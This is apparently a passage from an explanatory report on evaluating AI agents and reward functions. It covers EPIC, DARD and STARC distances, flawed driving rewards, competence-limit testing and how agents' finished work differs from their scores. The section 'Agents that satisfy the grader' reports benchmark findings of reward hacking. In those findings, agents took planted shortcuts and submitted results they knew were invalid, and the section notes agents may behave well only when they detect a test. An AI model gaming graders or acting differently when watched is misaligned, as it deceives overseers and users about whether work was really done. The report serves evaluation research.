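One such difference is the arbitrary scale of the rewards. Another is potential shaping, a kind of bonus that designers add to speed up learning. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. For the truck, the potential might rise as it approaches its destination. Ignoring discounting, the truck then gains a bonus for each street nearer and loses it again for each street further away. Its total bonus is therefore the same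 on every route between the same two points, and zero if it drives in a circle. If the designer rewarded the truck for getting nearer but did not penalise it for moving away, it would drive in circles for ever to collect more reward.

The calculation has four steps.

1. Collect a sample of transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. They might come from an agent that acts at random.
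2. Convert each reward function R to a standard form that cancels any potential shaping: C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + the average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The capitals stand for states and actions drawn at random.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over the sampled transitions. Correlation ignores scale.
4. Turn it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

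The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. To see why step 2 works, suppose a designer raises the potential of s. This lowers the reward for every move out of s by the same amount, so the average reward for leaving s falls by that amount too. The formula subtracts this average, so the two changes cancel. The other terms likewise cancel changes in the potential of s′ and constant shifts in reward.

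Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. If an agent follows the best policy for reward function B when the user's true reward function is A, the reward it loses is at most

16 × K × ‖A‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖A‖ is the typical size of A's rewards. K shows how well the sample covers the transitions that the best policies would meet, and its lowest possible value is 1. The limit holds even if the environment changes, but it is loose. With γ at 0.99 and K at 1, a distance of 0.01 still allows a loss of 16 times the typical reward, when earning that reward at every step would bring in 100 times as much. If the best policies would meet a transition that the sample lacks, K has no finite value and the guarantee disappears.

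### When the coin and the wall are zero apart

The coin example shows how much the distance depends on the sample. One reward function gives a point for reaching the coin, and another gives a point for reaching the right-hand end. Because both depend only on where a move finishes, step 2 subtracts a constant from each, and the distance depends only on their correlation. The table gives the distance for different invented samples, in which a tenth of the moves finish at the coin and a tenth at the right-hand end.

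| Share of arrivals at the coin where it is away from the end | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| All | −0.11 | 0.75 |

An evaluator who samples only the original levels will conclude that the two reward functions are equivalent. The formula is working properly, since nothing in her sample distinguishes them.

Gleave and colleagues built a misleading reward function called Mirage. It matches the true one except near a single spot in a maze, on the far side of a wall, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Measured on transitions from a random agent, which rarely reached that spot, Mirage's distance from the true reward function was 0.017. On transitions from an expert it was 0.00005, and on a mixture of the two it was 0.397. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30, while one trained on the true reward scored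 −5, so only the mixture adequately revealed the problem. They recommend sampling broadly from plausible transitions, because a test that treats the reward function as a black box can assess it only on the transitions the test covers.

### Impossible moves and worst-case losses

Step 2 of EPIC pairs states at random, including states that no real move could connect, such as a household robot at one end of a room and the same robot at the other end an instant later. A reward function written as a formula gives a sensible number for such a move, but a learned one may give any number because its training data contained nothing similar.

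*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) fixed much of this with a variant of EPIC called DARD. It draws the next states in step 2 from a transition model, so nearly all the moves it considers are possible. The paper tested EPIC and DARD on a simulated robot arm. Agents trained on a reward function learned from numerical labels scored 82, as good as agents trained on the true reward, while agents trained on one learned from pairwise comparisons scored only 33. With transitions from random actions, EPIC nevertheless gave the reward function learned from comparisons a smaller distance from the true reward (0.165) than the one learned from labels (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for comparisons and 0.050 for labels.

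One drawback of DARD is that it assumes the environment will keep working as the transition model predicts, whereas EPIC allows for changes. DARD is also sensitive to noise when neighbouring moves earn almost the same reward, as they do for a robot that moves in tiny steps. Finally, the DARD paper gives no upper bound on the loss from using the wrong reward function.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) try to provide a better guarantee than either. They object that EPIC's limit compares the loss with the size of the rewards, rather than with the difference in reward between the best and worst policies. If the worst policy earns 100 points and the best earns 101, a one-point loss is small compared with the rewards but is the largest loss possible. EPIC can also report a positive distance between reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment.

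STARC is a family of measures that standardise each reward function, divide it by its size and then calculate the distance between them. Standardising removes two differences that cannot matter, which are potential shaping and how reward is split among an action's possible outcomes when the average stays the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two streets with equal probability, giving 10 points for each street has the same average as giving 20 for one and nothing for the other.

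Let d be the STARC distance between the true reward function and a substitute. Suppose someone uses the substitute to choose between two policies. Measured by the true reward, the loss from this choice is never more than

U × (best policy's value − worst policy's value) × d

and for some pair of policies it is at least

L × (best policy's value − worst policy's value) × d

where U and L are positive constants for the given environment. EPIC has no equivalent of the second line. With both limits, a small distance is necessary as well as sufficient for a small worst-case loss. The distance is 0 only if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

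In random environments small enough for Skalse and colleagues to calculate everything, a STARC measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Larger environments require estimates from samples, and these can be far off. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for exact opposites was 1.71, so the ranking was still useful, but such estimates are too inaccurate for the formulas to give a meaningful limit. The guarantee also applies to only one environment at a time. In levels where the coin never moves, STARC correctly gives a distance of 0 between rewarding the coin and rewarding the wall, so an evaluator has to run it on the levels where the agent will be used.

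### When there is no true reward to compare with

All three distances need a true reward function for comparison, and a designer who had one would use it. Gleave and colleagues concede that such comparisons are rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing learned reward functions with one another, because several methods that arrive at a similar answer are more likely to be right. Agreement is some evidence, but methods that learn from the same people's judgements can make the same mistake.

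A more practical answer is to use people's preferences, which, like ranked outcomes, don't require anyone to assign points. If people agree that one course of events is better than another, the reward function should give it a higher total. If the function puts even one pair in the wrong order, it has a fault, though a single pair doesn't show how serious the fault is.

The choice of pairs matters more than their number. A thousand comparisons between levels with the coin at the end would reveal nothing about the coin, while one level with the coin in the middle might be enough. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2020) formulates the mathematical problem of finding the smallest set of questions that shows whether an agent's behaviour fits a person's values, and compares it to a driving test. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions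 can verify alignment across an infinite set of environments. Its exact tests are for rational agents, which always act according to their reward function. Real agents make mistakes, so the paper also develops approximate tests and tries them on grid worlds and a driving task.

Armstrong and colleagues used a single question of this kind to correct their CoinRun agent. Their company's proprietary algorithm analysed unrewarded levels with the coin in new places and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between two pictures, each typical of one candidate. After further training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels. An agent trained to pursue both candidates equally, without a human answer, got it in 65.4 per cent. CoinRun is an easy case because the algorithm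 had only two candidates to separate and a person could easily see the difference between them.

### Rewards for crashing

Designers can also inspect a reward function directly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) provides eight checks for this. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

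| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, and not only for results |
| Preference order | It gives a higher total to a trip that people agree is worse |
| Risk tolerance | It favours gambles that people would refuse |
| Loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in ways that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | It leaves out something that matters, such as passengers' comfort |
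| Redundant attributes | It counts the same result twice |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted it until one agent behaved well |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits details such as when an episode ends |

The group reviewed 19 publications on driving agents that learn by trial and error, and was confident that 13 used shaping. It studied ten of the 19 in detail. Eight of those ten had shaped rewards, and none of the eight came with a guarantee that the shaping was safe.

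The preference check compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions for which total reward could be calculated, seven gave the crash the higher total.

One of the seven reward functions came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of extra speed. It deducts 2 points each for being fully on the pavement or fully in another lane, but only 0.00002 points for a completely wrecked car, which the car can make up by driving another 0.02 millimetres. On a one-kilometre route, a car that accelerates to 60 kilometres an hour, then swerves out of its lane and wrecks itself halfway scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501 points. The parked car scores 0, and a car that completes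 the trip scores 1,003.

A perfect driver trained on this reward function would not crash on purpose, because completing the trip earns more than crashing. The fault matters when the agent can't be sure of driving safely. A sensible reward function would then favour staying parked, but this one favours setting out even if a crash halfway is certain.

The two reward functions that ranked the parked car higher failed the risk check. One of them, for crossing a junction, gave −10.1 points for a crash, −1 for staying put and 0.8 for a successful crossing. The agent should be indifferent between waiting and going when its chance of success p satisfies

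−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.83. The reward function therefore favours going even when nearly one attempt in six will end in a crash. None of the nine demanded safer driving than the group's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that.

These totals rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where safety standards don't apply. But the failures are so large that different assumptions would hardly change the result. A better defence of these reward functions is that a heavy penalty for crashes can teach an agent early in training never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it as the agent improves. The designer should still include the full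 penalty in the true reward function and treat the lighter one as a temporary training aid.

All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. This tends to remove obvious loopholes, but it fits the reward function to one learning algorithm and one set of test roads. It also brings back the problem of telling a faulty reward from faulty training.

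The checks need human judgement, which limits their use. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive way to validate driving rewards. It called for an automatic method, because nobody can identify every unwanted behaviour by hand that a reward function might encourage on real roads.

### What the description leaves out

Most of these methods test whether a reward function correctly ranks the situations it can describe. Israelsen and colleagues call this correctness and treat it as one of two parts of alignment with the user's intent. The other is coverage, meaning that the agent's description of the task includes everything that matters to the user.

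The truck's states leave out the condition of the cargo, so no reward function defined on them can assign different rewards to intact and crushed doughnuts. An evaluator could compare the truck's reward function with the best possible one on the same states and get a distance of 0, yet the truck could still deliver crushed doughnuts. The designer has to add the condition of the cargo to the states before she can penalise damage to it.

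Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that measures coverage, but they list properties that such a measure should have. It should rise when a designer adds a relevant feature and fall when she removes one. It should also give the same result for any two descriptions that work equally well, and every task has infinitely many of those. Coverage is difficult to measure because one would have to compare the description with a complete list of what matters, and a designer who had that list could build the description from it. To measure correctness, one can instead use a person's preferences between situations that the agent already represents.

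Knox and colleagues suggest checking a reward function for missing attributes by going through the possible effects of driving, including journey time, fuel, wear, obedience to the law, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car. Such a list can reveal an omission but can't rule out others. Israelsen and colleagues speculate that language models could one day help by questioning users about their goals.

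### Agents that satisfy the grader

An agent built on a language model usually receives its task in words. Its developers may have used reward functions in training, but as CoinRun shows, a trained agent need not pursue what its reward function specified. Since evaluators can't determine the agent's goal from a formula, they look for situations in which the grader's criteria differ from the instructions, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score in such a situation without doing the intended task.

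Tests of this kind became common in 2025 and 2026. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which covers passes that agents have not earned, cites ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie from 2025 and several newer tests. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses machine-learning tasks on synthetic tabular data, with planted shortcuts that let an agent raise its score without building a valid model. The benchmark classed 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid work lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had themselves recognised as invalid.

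These details help narrow down the cause. If the agents had misunderstood what the user wanted, a clearer prompt should have made a large difference. If they had failed to notice that a shortcut was improper, they would not have recognised their own results as invalid. The remaining explanation is that the agents often gave high scores more weight than valid work when choosing what to do, at least in these tasks.

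Every task contained a planted shortcut, and all the shortcuts belonged to three types, so the 57.1 per cent does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. *BAITBENCH* overstates its result when it calls the figure a lower bound on how often agents will inflate their scores when they can, because agents may take real shortcuts less often if those are harder to find than planted ones. The agents also ran in different supporting software, such as Claude Code and Codex, which makes it harder to attribute differences between them to the models alone.

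A high rate also doesn't show that an agent has one fixed goal of maximising its score. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted several goals until the group made the wall passable, and a language model's behaviour can fit many more. For example, an agent might take a shortcut only because it can't do the task properly. An evaluator can check this by removing the shortcut and running the same task again. If the agent then does the work, it had the ability and took the shortcut anyway. If it fails, the first result may reflect its ability as much as its goal.

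Low rates are also ambiguous, because an agent may behave well only when it detects a test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) does not mention evaluation or monitoring in its instructions, and lets agents discover weaknesses in the grading as they work. It measures whether agents exploit these weaknesses, but not whether they would act differently if they believed that nobody was checking. To find that out, an evaluator would have to give an agent the same task with and without signs of a test and compare the rates.

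## How can one find where an agent's competence ends?

Running the same task under two conditions can show whether an agent behaves differently during a test. It can also help show the agent's scope of competence, the range of tasks and conditions in which it meets a competence standard. A success rate does not show where that range ends because it averages over a sample of cases.

Roboticists have found it hard to talk about scope because they use "proficient" in different senses. Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich recall many such conversations in *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, and propose four prepositions to keep the senses apart.

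| An agent is proficient... | Goals | System configurations | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| at | One | One | One |
| within | One | Several | Several |
| across | Several | One | One |
| over | Several | Several | Several |

They concede that the choice of words is somewhat arbitrary. The table also covers only four of the eight possible combinations. For example, it has no word for one truck doing one job in many cities, a case a dispatcher might well want to know about.

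Testing every case is rarely possible. A robot with three parts that can each work or fail has eight configurations to test, and one with 20 such parts has over a million, even in a single environment. An evaluator can instead declare the scope of the agent's competence in advance, search for its limits by changing the conditions, or infer it from the agent's measured abilities.

### Declared limits

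Developers of self-driving cars declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they designed the car to drive itself. These conditions can include the area, types of road, speed, time of day and weather. Waymo's cars, for example, drive only on roads that the company has already mapped. Testers use the declaration to choose which conditions to sample, and the car uses it to determine when to stop or hand over to a person.

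But a declared domain describes what the designers intended, and the car's competence may be narrower, as Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses showed. The school district's request to keep the cars off the road at school times would in effect have narrowed the domain to match the cars' competence. A car may also drive well in places its developer has excluded out of caution.

The car must also detect when it is leaving its domain. This is easy when the limit is the edge of a map, but harder when it is fog, because fog may affect the same camera that has to detect it.

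### A robot that checks its assumptions

*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, by Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, describes assumption-alignment tracking, in which a robot checks the conditions its software depends on.

The test robot is a simulated blue disc that has to reach a red charger in a maze before a deadline. An overhead camera films the maze. One program turns the pictures into a map, a second plans a path and a third drives the wheels. The mapping program assumes that the picture has little noise and that nothing else in the maze is red or blue. The planner assumes that obstacles stay where they are, and the driving program assumes that the wheels run straight. The designers wrote 23 checkers, short routines that report at each moment whether an assumption holds. They wrote none for the assumption that the camera is in the right place because it was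 too difficult to check.

Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, give the method in full. They add progress checkers, which record things like the robot's average speed and how much of the distance it has covered. The method works like this:

1. The designers collect training runs, some of them with faults. For each recorded moment, they store the checkers' readings and a multiplier η, which is the time the robot still needed divided by the time its planner expected.
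2. On a new task, the robot smooths the readings from its assumption checkers so that a single false alarm has less effect. The smoothed reading is f(t) = 0.3 × f(t − 1) + 0.7 × v(t), where v(t) is the latest reading.
3. It finds the stored moments with the most similar readings. The first version used the closest 15.
4. Each match gives a forecast of the total time, which is the time elapsed plus η times the remaining time that the planner expects.
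5. The predicted chance of success is the share of matches whose forecast meets the deadline, with closer matches counting for more.

Suppose the robot is 50 seconds into a task with a 150-second deadline, and its planner estimates that the rest will take 60 seconds. The five closest matches have multipliers of 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3, so the forecasts are 116, 122, 140, 170 and 230 seconds. Three of the five meet the deadline, so if all five count equally, the predicted chance of success is 60 per cent.

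### How good are the forecasts?

Cao and colleagues tested the method on three robots.

| Robot | Task | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated disc | Reach the charger within 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the maze | 82 runs in two mazes | 82 runs in two other mazes |
| Simulated robot on a grid | Reach a goal with limited moves and collisions | The robot's picture of its world is right, or wrong in one respect | The picture is wrong in two respects |
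| Sawyer, a real robot arm | Arrange nine blocks within 300 seconds | 30 runs, 20 of them with altered camera settings | 30 more runs with the same mixture |

In the mazes, runs with more broken assumptions took longer (correlations between 0.78 and 0.89). A baseline forecast based on progress alone eventually separated successes from failures well on all three robots, but forecasts that used the assumption checkers did so earlier. The advantage was largest for the disc and the arm, whose cameras show the whole scene from the start, whereas the grid robot has to move around before it can detect that its model of the world is wrong.

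Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, measured forecast accuracy in two ways. The first is the chance that a successful case gets a higher forecast than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.92 for the disc and 0.77 for the arm. The second is the average gap between the forecast and the observed success rate, which was 9 percentage points for the disc and 24 for the arm. The arm's forecasts were therefore moderately good at ranking cases but poor as probabilities. With more training data, the arm's figures improved to 0.89 and 17 points.

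The group also trained a second model to judge whether each forecast was right, using clues such as how closely the present situation resembled past ones. For the arm, it scored 0.95 at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. The 0.77 was for telling successes from failures, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

### Assumptions that nobody listed

One objection to the method is that a robot depends on more assumptions than anyone can list. Another is that a broken assumption does not always cause a failure.

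The second objection is factually correct. *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot* (Cao, Crandall and colleagues, 2023) reports that the disc often broke the assumption that it steadily approaches its goal, even under normal conditions, because successful paths are not always ideal. In one run with the arm, slight changes in the lighting set off several checkers, but the arm finished in just under a minute. The forecast stayed high because the training runs included similar cases. The method learns from these runs how much delay usually follows a broken assumption, so it can cope with harmless violations that resemble those in the training runs.

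The forecasts are much less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Sixty seconds into one test, the experimenters damaged a wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles. The fault was at least twice as severe as any in the training runs. The checkers detected it immediately, but the robot kept predicting success for a long time because its closest matches were milder cases.

A detector trained only on normal runs could help find where an agent's competence ends. Cao and colleagues' detectors gave abnormal moments a higher alarm score than normal ones about 97 per cent of the time for the disc and 93 per cent for the arm, using the best algorithm for each. Such a detector can flag unfamiliar conditions, but it can't predict whether the robot will fail in them.

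The objection about unlisted assumptions is harder to answer. Cao and colleagues accept that it may be infeasible to identify them all, and they use the progress checkers as a backup. In one test, a person moved each block away as the arm reached for it. The checker for the assumption that the world is stationary malfunctioned, and the forecast based on assumptions alone stayed high. The forecasts that included progress fell within 30 to 40 seconds. Such a backup works only after the robot has started to do badly, which is too late if the first sign of trouble is a collision.

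The maze experiments also gave the method an advantage, because the disc had a checker for each fault the experimenters varied, namely camera noise, camera distortion, wheel speed and drift. Good forecasts under those faults are weak evidence that the method would forecast well under faults nobody considered. The checkers also take a lot of work to write. The disc's self-assessment took over 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for everything else it does. For the faults tested, the sensor checkers alone gave good forecasts, so a designer may not need to write them all.

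### Hiding the opponent's paddle

An evaluator can also change the conditions and see when the agent fails, which doesn't require a list of the software's assumptions. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face, or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

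Reinforcement-learning agents made a similar substitution in Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents list the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball, so the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99.

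The group then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The readable agents and ordinary deep networks both fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice, had not revealed this weakness. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a competent player. When the group removed the opponent from the readable agent's inputs, the agent learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible.

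Like the CoinRun agent, this agent relied on the wrong one of two cues that coincided throughout training. Its competence ends where the cues no longer coincide, whether an evaluator calls the fault a wrong goal or a poor grasp of the game.

### Easier games and lower scores

An agent may fail a harder version of a task only because of the added difficulty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore made mostly changes that should keep a game equally difficult or make it easier. They altered the memory of Atari games as they ran, and tested agents trained only on the original games. The table gives typical scores before and after some of the changes, for agents trained with three well-known learning algorithms.

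| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Frostbite: the ice floes stay still and in line | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Asterix: the hero is Obelix | 10,212 → 3,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |

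About 130 people played 15 of the games, each playing one game and its altered version. Their scores rose on the altered version in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep networks, lost more than half its score in ten of the 15. Agents given a list of objects instead of raw pixels were unaffected by colour changes, as expected, but many still failed when the change affected how the game worked. The readable decision-tree agents did better, losing less than 30 per cent of their score in nine games.

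The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because people could keep learning during the test and the agents could not. Each person played the original game for at least 25 minutes and then the altered game for another 15. People had also seen red objects before, while the agents had trained on a single game with fixed colours. The results show that a change of colour can end a trained agent's competence at a game, but they don't show that these agents would learn a new version more slowly than people.

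Scores can also mislead when a change to the game affects how many points are available. IMPALA's score in Asterix rose almost 70-fold, but the agent probably did not play 70 times better. An evaluator should compare each score with what a good player could earn in the same version of the game.

These agents learned from one game at a time, so the results do not carry over directly to models trained on a wide range of data. But language models have shown a related weakness. Mitchell and a colleague gave GPT-3 and later GPT models puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They then changed the order of the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, while the models did substantially worse. That result is now old, but the test is easy to repeat with a new model.

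### One change at a time

Roboticists use the same approach for robots that handle objects. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, two benchmarks from 2025, change the conditions of familiar tasks and test how well robot policies still perform. Comparing the scores before and after each change shows which changes make a policy fail.

Changes in conditions can also interact. In an invented example, a robot arm picks up a cup 95 per cent of the time under normal conditions and 90 per cent when either the light is dim or someone has moved the camera, but only 20 per cent when both happen. Testing each change separately would miss this. Ten possible changes make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so an evaluator has to choose the combinations that matter most for the intended use.

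If a condition can vary by degrees, such as the angle of the camera, the evaluator can search for the limit by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose a robot arm works at 0 degrees and fails at 64. She tests it at 32 degrees, then at 16 or 48 depending on the result, and so on. Six tests narrow the limit to within one degree, though each test needs enough runs to estimate a success rate. This method is reliable only if there is a single limit. An arm with its own lamp might work in daylight and in darkness but fail at dusk, and a search by halving could miss that gap.

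A single change can alter more than the evaluator intended. Mitchell describes a long dispute about whether babies prefer helpful characters. In a 2007 study, babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down, and they usually reached for the helper. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced only in the helpful scenes. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, babies preferred the puppet that pushed. One of the original researchers replied that other small differences in the new scenes might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. A later replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

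An evaluator who changes a robot's surroundings faces the same problem. For example, moving the camera may also hide part of the cup, and the evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether the arm failed because of the camera's new position or because part of the cup was hidden.

### Twenty questions instead of a million tests

An evaluator can avoid many tests by assuming that an agent's abilities have a simple structure. Verma, Srivastava and colleagues use this idea to learn readable descriptions of what a black-box agent can do, by querying the agent about what would happen in chosen situations.

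For example, suppose an evaluator wants to know under what conditions a warehouse robot can pick up boxes. She lists three possible conditions: an empty gripper, a charged battery and an open door. Each is either necessary or not, so there are eight possible descriptions of the robot's ability. She asks whether the robot could pick up a box with an empty gripper and a charged battery but the door closed. If it could, the door doesn't have to be open, and four of the eight descriptions are wrong. Two more questions, one about the battery and one about the gripper, leave a single description, such as "The robot can pick up a box if its gripper is empty and its battery is charged."

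With 20 possible conditions, over a million descriptions are possible, but 20 questions are enough to find the right one. A simulator can provide the answers, so the robot does not have to drain its battery 20 times. The description is easier to use than a success rate, because a warehouse manager can read it and check whether the conditions hold in her building.

The saving depends on assuming that each condition is either necessary on its own or irrelevant. If the robot needs either an open door or a charged battery, but not both, the answers will suggest that neither matters. The description is also limited to the listed vocabulary, so if the robot drops boxes on wet floors and nobody listed wet floors, the description will leave them out. If the robot succeeds only some of the time, the queries must be repeated and the description must include probabilities.

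### Matching demands to abilities

When tasks vary in difficulty, an evaluator can measure how much ability each task demands and how much the agent has. This suits such tasks better than yes-or-no conditions. Zhou and colleagues introduced the ADeLe scales in 2025 to predict a system's success on new tasks by comparing the tasks' demands with a profile of the system's abilities.

A simplified version with one scale shows how such a prediction can work. Suppose experts rate tasks from 1 to 5 by how much planning they require. The evaluator tests an agent on tasks at every level and fits a curve:

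chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(a − d)))

Here d is the task's demand and a is the agent's ability, which is the level at which it succeeds half the time. METR's time horizon works in a similar way, with human working time as its only scale. For an agent with an ability of 3, the curve gives these chances:

| Planning demand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% |

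Now suppose one benchmark has 50 tasks at level 1, 40 at level 2 and 10 at level 3. The agent's expected score is 89 per cent. On another benchmark, with 10 tasks at level 2, 40 at level 3 and 50 at level 4, its expected score is 35 per cent. The scores differ only because the benchmarks contain different tasks. A user with a new level 4 task can expect the agent to succeed about one time in eight, whichever score the developer advertises.

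A profile across several scales can also explain a failure. If a task requires level 2 planning and level 4 arithmetic, and the agent has an ability of 3 in both, arithmetic is the likely obstacle. One way to estimate the agent's overall chance of success is to multiply its chances on the two scales, which gives about 10 per cent. This assumes that the agent has to meet both demands and that skill at planning can't make up for weak arithmetic.

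The predictions can only be as good as the scales. A truck whose search was deep enough for a map with 13 intersections failed on one with 45, and a profile that ignored map size would not have predicted the failure. Whoever rates the tasks must not know which ones the agent failed, because otherwise the ratings just repeat the results. The predictions should be tested on tasks from a source that wasn't used to fit the curve. The profile adds information only if these predictions beat a forecast that gives every new task the agent's average success rate.

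### Are these still outcome measures?

Most of these methods depend on outcomes. Assumption-alignment tracking learns from how long past runs took. The Atari tests compare scores, the warehouse robot's description comes from what would happen if it tried to pick up a box, and an ability profile is a curve fitted to successes and failures. These methods differ from a plain success rate in that the evaluator chooses or records the conditions of each attempt, so they are better described as well-designed outcome measures than as alternatives to outcome measures.

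That helps settle part of the dispute about what outcomes can measure. An average discards the conditions under which an agent succeeded or failed, but an evaluator who records them can use the same results to estimate where the agent will fail next. She still has to think of the right conditions to test, and outcomes alone may not suggest them. Pong had been a standard test for years before anyone hid the paddle, an idea that came from reading a decision tree. The tree pointed to the fault, and the lost games confirmed that it also affected networks nobody could read.

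## What do an agent's actions and finished work show that its score does not?

An evaluator can compare an agent's score with its finished work and the record of every step it took, even though an agent built on a language model has no decision tree for her to read. The comparison sometimes shows that the agent succeeded by breaking a rule, that it delivered work nobody would accept, or that it did well and the test was wrong.

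### What goes into a score

Suppose an evaluator tests whether an agent can book flights by giving it a task and a simulated airline with a database of reservations. The model can only produce text, so a surrounding program, called a scaffold or harness, carries out the actions described in that text and sends back the results. The transcript records all of this. The final state is the contents of the database when the agent stops. A grader, which can be a program, another language model or a person, then decides whether the agent succeeded.

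Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes an agent's transcript from the final state of its environment. An agent may finish by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the evaluator needs to know whether the database contains a reservation. The guide also notes that any test of an agent measures the model and its harness together.

Each part can make the score too high or too low. Several of the examples below come from the guide.

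| Part | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The answer is available online | The instructions omit something the grader requires |
| Harness | It gives the agent help that users won't have | It lacks a tool the agent needs |
| Environment | Files from earlier attempts reveal the answer | The computer runs out of memory |
| Transcript | The grader believes the agent's claim that it finished | The grader insists on one order of steps |
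| Final state | The check ignores damage elsewhere | The check allows only one of several good results |
| Grader | Its tests cover only part of the request | It rejects 96.12 because it expects 96.124991 |

### Code that passes its tests

Programming benchmarks usually grade an agent's code with automatic tests. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the agent gets a real problem report from an open-source project and has to write a patch, a set of code changes that fixes the problem. In the actual project, a patch also has to satisfy the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

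METR's *Research Update* (2025) evaluated an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed all the tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that the projects could not accept any of them without further work.

| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
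|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code | 64% | 50% |

Only the first row, which covers the main function, differs much between the columns. The tests were written to check that function, and passing them revealed little about the other four faults. The patches that passed still had some value, because METR estimated that a person could repair one in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task.

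Four patches are too few to estimate a rejection rate. Even if maintainers would accept half of all patches that pass the tests, they would reject all four one time in 16. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a much larger comparison, in which four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 had passed the tests. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

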